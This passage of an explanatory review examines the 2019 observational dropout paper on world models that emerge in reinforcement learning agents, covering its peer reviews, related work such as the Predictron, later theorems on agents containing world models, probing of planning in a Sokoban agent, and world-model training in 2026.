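In the grid world, the model handles only two directions, down and right, probably because of the habits of the policy that trained alongside it. The apples and fires lie at random, so nothing about the task makes right more important than left or down more important than up. The 2007 predictors seem to have suited one particular controller in much the same way. The paper doesn't report how often the policy moved in each direction, which would be a simple check. If it did mostly move down and right, the model would be unreliable for a new policy with other habits.

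The most useful models also came from agents that missed many of their observations. The probability p of seeing a real observation was about 3–5% for cart-pole, 40% for car racing and 50% for the grid world, where the researchers judged the models by eye. The reward hardly depends on the model if the agent sees too many real observations, but if it sees too few, it loses track of the environment and its score is a poor measure of the model's quality.

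The tasks may differ because of how much new information each step brings. The cart-pole is deterministic and fully visible, so a good forecast can stay useful over a long gap. A moving car keeps reaching new stretches of a random track, and each move on the grid reveals a row or column that the agent couldn't see before. No model can predict that information, so these agents need to look more often. This explanation is tentative because the paper measured model quality differently in each task: by the score of a transferred policy, the score of a linear policy on hidden units, and the appearance of a correlation map. On their poster, Freeman and colleagues leave the best value of p as an open question.

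## Peer review, later citations and newer evidence

### What the reviewers thought

In the reviews NeurIPS published, all three reviewers liked the idea and the writing. Their main doubt was whether anyone had a reason to use the method. Reviewer 3 wrote that the experiments showed "only that it might be possible to do this", not why one would want to, and rated the paper's significance low to medium. The submitted version did not compare observational dropout with any other method, and this reviewer found it unacceptable to omit a comparison with a model trained explicitly to predict.

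Reviewer 2 was the most favourable and considered the analysis of how many observations to hide the paper's main contribution. But the tasks were very simple, and the reviewer found it hard to tell whether the method would work outside simulation. Reviewer 1 wanted evidence that the learned models help with new tasks.

NeurIPS also published the reply by Freeman and colleagues. They had hesitated to include baselines because model-based learning was already a mature field, and a direct comparison would suggest that they meant to compete with existing methods. They added the two predictive models for cart-pole and the published car-racing scores, and admitted that they had not expected their own car-racing result to come so close to those scores. The baselines provided the requested comparison but no reason to prefer the method, since by the researchers' own account its advantage on cart-pole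 disappeared against a wider predictive model.

In the updated reviews, Reviewer 3 appreciated the baselines and the frank discussion, but still saw no answer to the main question, why one would learn a model this way instead of by explicit prediction. Reviewer 1 kept the original score, called the paper's significance preliminary and asked for a more compelling argument in the final version. Reviewer 2 still favoured acceptance if the researchers made the promised changes, but "would not be upset if it gets rejected".

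The meta-review, the conference's short summary of the case for the paper by Freeman and colleagues, praised it as a first step towards learning only the features that a task needs. It treated tying each model to one task as a strength, whereas Reviewer 1 saw this as the key weakness.

### The Predictron

Reviewers 1 and 3 both asked for a comparison with the Predictron, a system that David Silver and colleagues described in 2017. It learns three things together: a compact internal state, a model of how that state changes, and an estimate of each state's value, meaning the total reward that should follow from it. Training pushes the values towards satisfying the Bellman equation,

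$$V(s_t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}),$$

where $r_t$ is the next reward and $\gamma$, a number no greater than 1, sets how much later rewards count. The internal states don't have to look like observations as long as they lead to the right values.

In their reply, Freeman and colleagues agreed that observational dropout and the Predictron both aim for a model that emerges from optimising something else, but they named two differences. In observational dropout, each run of generated observations ends with a real one, which ties the model's imagined steps back to real observations. Observational dropout also places no requirement on value estimates, and the model only has to help a policy learn. They suggested combining the two methods by sometimes giving a Predictron its own one-step prediction in place of a real frame.

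The Predictron had already learned without predicting observations, which narrows what was new in 2019, but it still learned by predicting reward. Freeman and colleagues removed that target too, which makes their result more surprising and their training signal much less informative.

### Would the models help with a new task?

Reviewer 1 considered the lack of evidence on unseen tasks crucial, because reuse is a major reason for learning models. As an example, the reviewer suggested training an agent to drive forwards around the racetrack and then testing it on driving backwards. A model that predicts the next state from the current state and action could presumably handle this, but it was unclear whether a model trained on the reward for driving forwards would.

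Freeman and colleagues conceded that their models are in one sense "bad" at generalising, because they learn only the dynamics relevant to their task. Their example was the grid-world models that handled only some directions. They considered the models "good" in another sense, because the same dynamics may matter in other tasks, such as balancing a pole from a starting angle not seen in training.

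That example changes the starting point but not the task, so it doesn't answer the reviewer. The transfer tests don't either, because the new policy is trained on the same reward as the old one. A direct test would keep a trained cart-pole model and change the reward, for instance to favour holding the cart near one end of the track. If a policy trained in the model on the new reward then succeeded on the real cart-pole, the model would have learned more than its original reward required.

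### How later papers used the work

Nair, Savarese and Finn made a similar objection in *Goal-Aware Prediction* (2020). They list the 2019 paper among the methods most similar to their own, but say that such methods depend heavily on supervision for a specific task. They were working on what they call objective mismatch, which arises when researchers train a model to predict everything and then use it for one task.

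Their description of the method is slightly inaccurate. They write that the model's objective is for a policy to earn high reward "from training in it", but that describes the transfer test, not how the model was trained.

Nair and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a partial model can be enough. Suppose an agent compares several sequences of actions in its model and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. They prove that its choice costs at most $\varepsilon$ more than the best sequence if the model meets two conditions:

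- Its error about the best sequence is less than $\varepsilon$.
- Its error about any sequence that is more than $\varepsilon$ worse is less than that sequence's extra cost minus $\varepsilon$.

If the best sequence has a cost of 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 1, the model's estimate of that cost has to be within 1, but its estimate for a sequence with a cost of 30 can be off by almost 19. Nair and colleagues checked this in a simple navigation task with 100 candidate sequences. Adding noise to the model's predictions for the ten best sequences sharply reduced the success rate, while adding the same noise to worse sequences made little difference.

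This supports the 2019 suggestion that a model can leave out much of its environment. However, Nair and colleagues kept the prediction loss and changed what the model predicts. Their model receives the current state and a goal and learns to predict the remaining difference between them, so its predictions omit anything that already matches the goal. They train it without reward by treating states the agent happened to reach as goals, and the resulting model can be used for goals it has not seen before.

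Fu, Peng and Lee (2023), in *Go Beyond Imagination*, cite the 2019 paper together with Ha and Schmidhuber's work as showing that an agent's world model is "implicitly a forward model", the assumption that Freeman and colleagues set out to question. The citation is defensible if it refers to what Freeman and colleagues' networks learned, but Fu and colleagues don't build on that result. For their grid-world tasks, they use 100,000 steps of random play to train a model to predict observations. They then reward an agent for reaching places from which the model predicts many states that are new in that episode.

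### A theorem about agents with many goals

Freeman and colleagues showed that a predictive model can arise without a prediction loss. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must develop one, however they are trained.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and a way to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a door and then a desk, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

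Let $P$ be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can give the agent different goals and watch what it does can then calculate an estimate $\hat P$ with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, a questioner estimates a probability from the agent's choices between two bets, without looking inside its network. Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. The questioner sets a goal that the agent can meet if the door opens at most $k$ times in its next 100 pushes, or if it opens more than $k$ times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent chooses the likelier one, so it bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switches to "at most $k$" when $k$ reaches about 30. Dividing the switching point by 100 gives an estimate of 0.3.

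For this door and an agent that never chooses wrongly, the bound on the error is 0.65 at depth 2, which is almost useless. At depth 101 it is 0.065. An agent that can handle only short goals therefore needn't have learned much about its environment. Richens and colleagues also prove that if all of an agent's goals concern only the next state, even an optimal policy gives no useful information about the transition probabilities.

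They tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals of every depth tested, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state. The bound for random agents is looser. It also requires $\delta$ to be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two bets by coin flip would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing.

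In one of Cifuentes's examples, which is close to observational dropout, a sensor reports the true state or, with a fixed probability, only the word "FAIL". But the extension depends on how the goals are worded. They refer to true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If they referred to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the environment at all, for example if every state looked the same. The goals also have no time limit, and Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if there were a penalty for slowness.

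Neither version covers the 2019 agents, because each agent pursued a single reward and took no goal as input. Nobody can offer such an agent different bets, and a single policy is usually compatible with many environments. For example, the simple pole-balancing controller works on both the real pole and a wrong model of it, so nobody could tell from the controller alone which is real.

The theorem may explain why the 2019 models were so incomplete, since an agent trained on one task has little reason to learn the rest of its environment. It also adds a condition to the paper's argument from biology. Richens and colleagues suggest that animals would need a world model if they had to solve varied tasks on the first attempt, perhaps because failure could kill them. Animals must pursue many goals to survive, whereas each of the 2019 agents had only one.

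### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The theorem shows that a policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for such use in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

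The agent has a recurrent network with three layers, each holding a grid of numbers that matches the board. The network updates these layers three times before each move. The researchers trained the agent with a model-free method, and it solved 97.3% of new levels.

Bush and colleagues used probes, simple linear classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it and from which direction it would do so the next time. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square and in which direction it would do so the next time. On the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions, where 1 is perfect. A larger probe given the raw contents of a square and its neighbours scored only about 0.4, so the network had computed much of the answer itself.

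The probes' outputs form a map of the agent's intended route. Over successive updates, the map grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before its first move, the map predicted the agent's actions more accurately.

To test whether the agent acts on this map, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with the same choice for a box. They then altered the network's internal numbers so that the map showed the long route. When they changed the third layer, the agent followed the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of the first set and 80.6% of the second. With random changes of similar size, it did so in 27.8% and 4.1%. The effect was weakest for box routes in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5% for random changes.

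Bush and colleagues give stronger evidence than the 2019 paper that an agent uses predictions it was never trained to make. Unlike in the 2019 paper, no observations were hidden from the agent, and it needed foresight because mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent. However, the map forecasts the agent's own moves and their effect on the boxes. Nobody could train a new policy inside it, because it doesn't take any action and return the next observation as a world model would.

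The architecture probably also helped, as it did in the 2019 grid world, because the network's layers have the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues report preliminary signs of planning in a more ordinary network without recurrence, and less clear results in a small version of Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### How researchers train world models in 2026

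Explicit prediction is still the usual way to build a world model. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) describes the standard approach as training the model to maximize the probability of the observations that actually followed. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) explains that this is appealing because an agent can learn once how its environment responds to actions, then reuse that knowledge when its goal changes. Observational dropout doesn't keep knowledge of the environment separate from the goal, since the reward for one task shapes everything the model learns.

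The target of the prediction has changed. According to Oh, many modern world models work with compressed states instead of raw observations. Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 model already did so, but they trained its compression to reconstruct the image. Some newer models don't use reconstruction. Zenke Lab's *New paper*, a post about a 2026 workshop paper, describes Dreamer-CDP, a variant of the Dreamer family of agents that predicts its own next internal state and never reconstructs an image. The lab says reconstruction can make an agent focus on visual detail irrelevant to its task. Dreamer-CDP matched the reconstructing version of Dreamer on Crafter, a game inspired by Minecraft, where earlier variants without reconstruction had done worse. This result comes from only one benchmark, but it weakens the case for predicting every pixel.

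Predicting internal states creates a new problem. In Zhu's extreme example, a network that turns every observation into the same constant can predict its next state perfectly while encoding nothing about its environment. Some researchers prevent this by adding a loss term that keeps the internal states spread out. Others train the model to predict rewards or values as well, which forces it to keep information that matters for the task. This second approach is closest to the 2019 idea, but its models still learn from prediction errors, whereas Freeman and colleagues used only the total reward.
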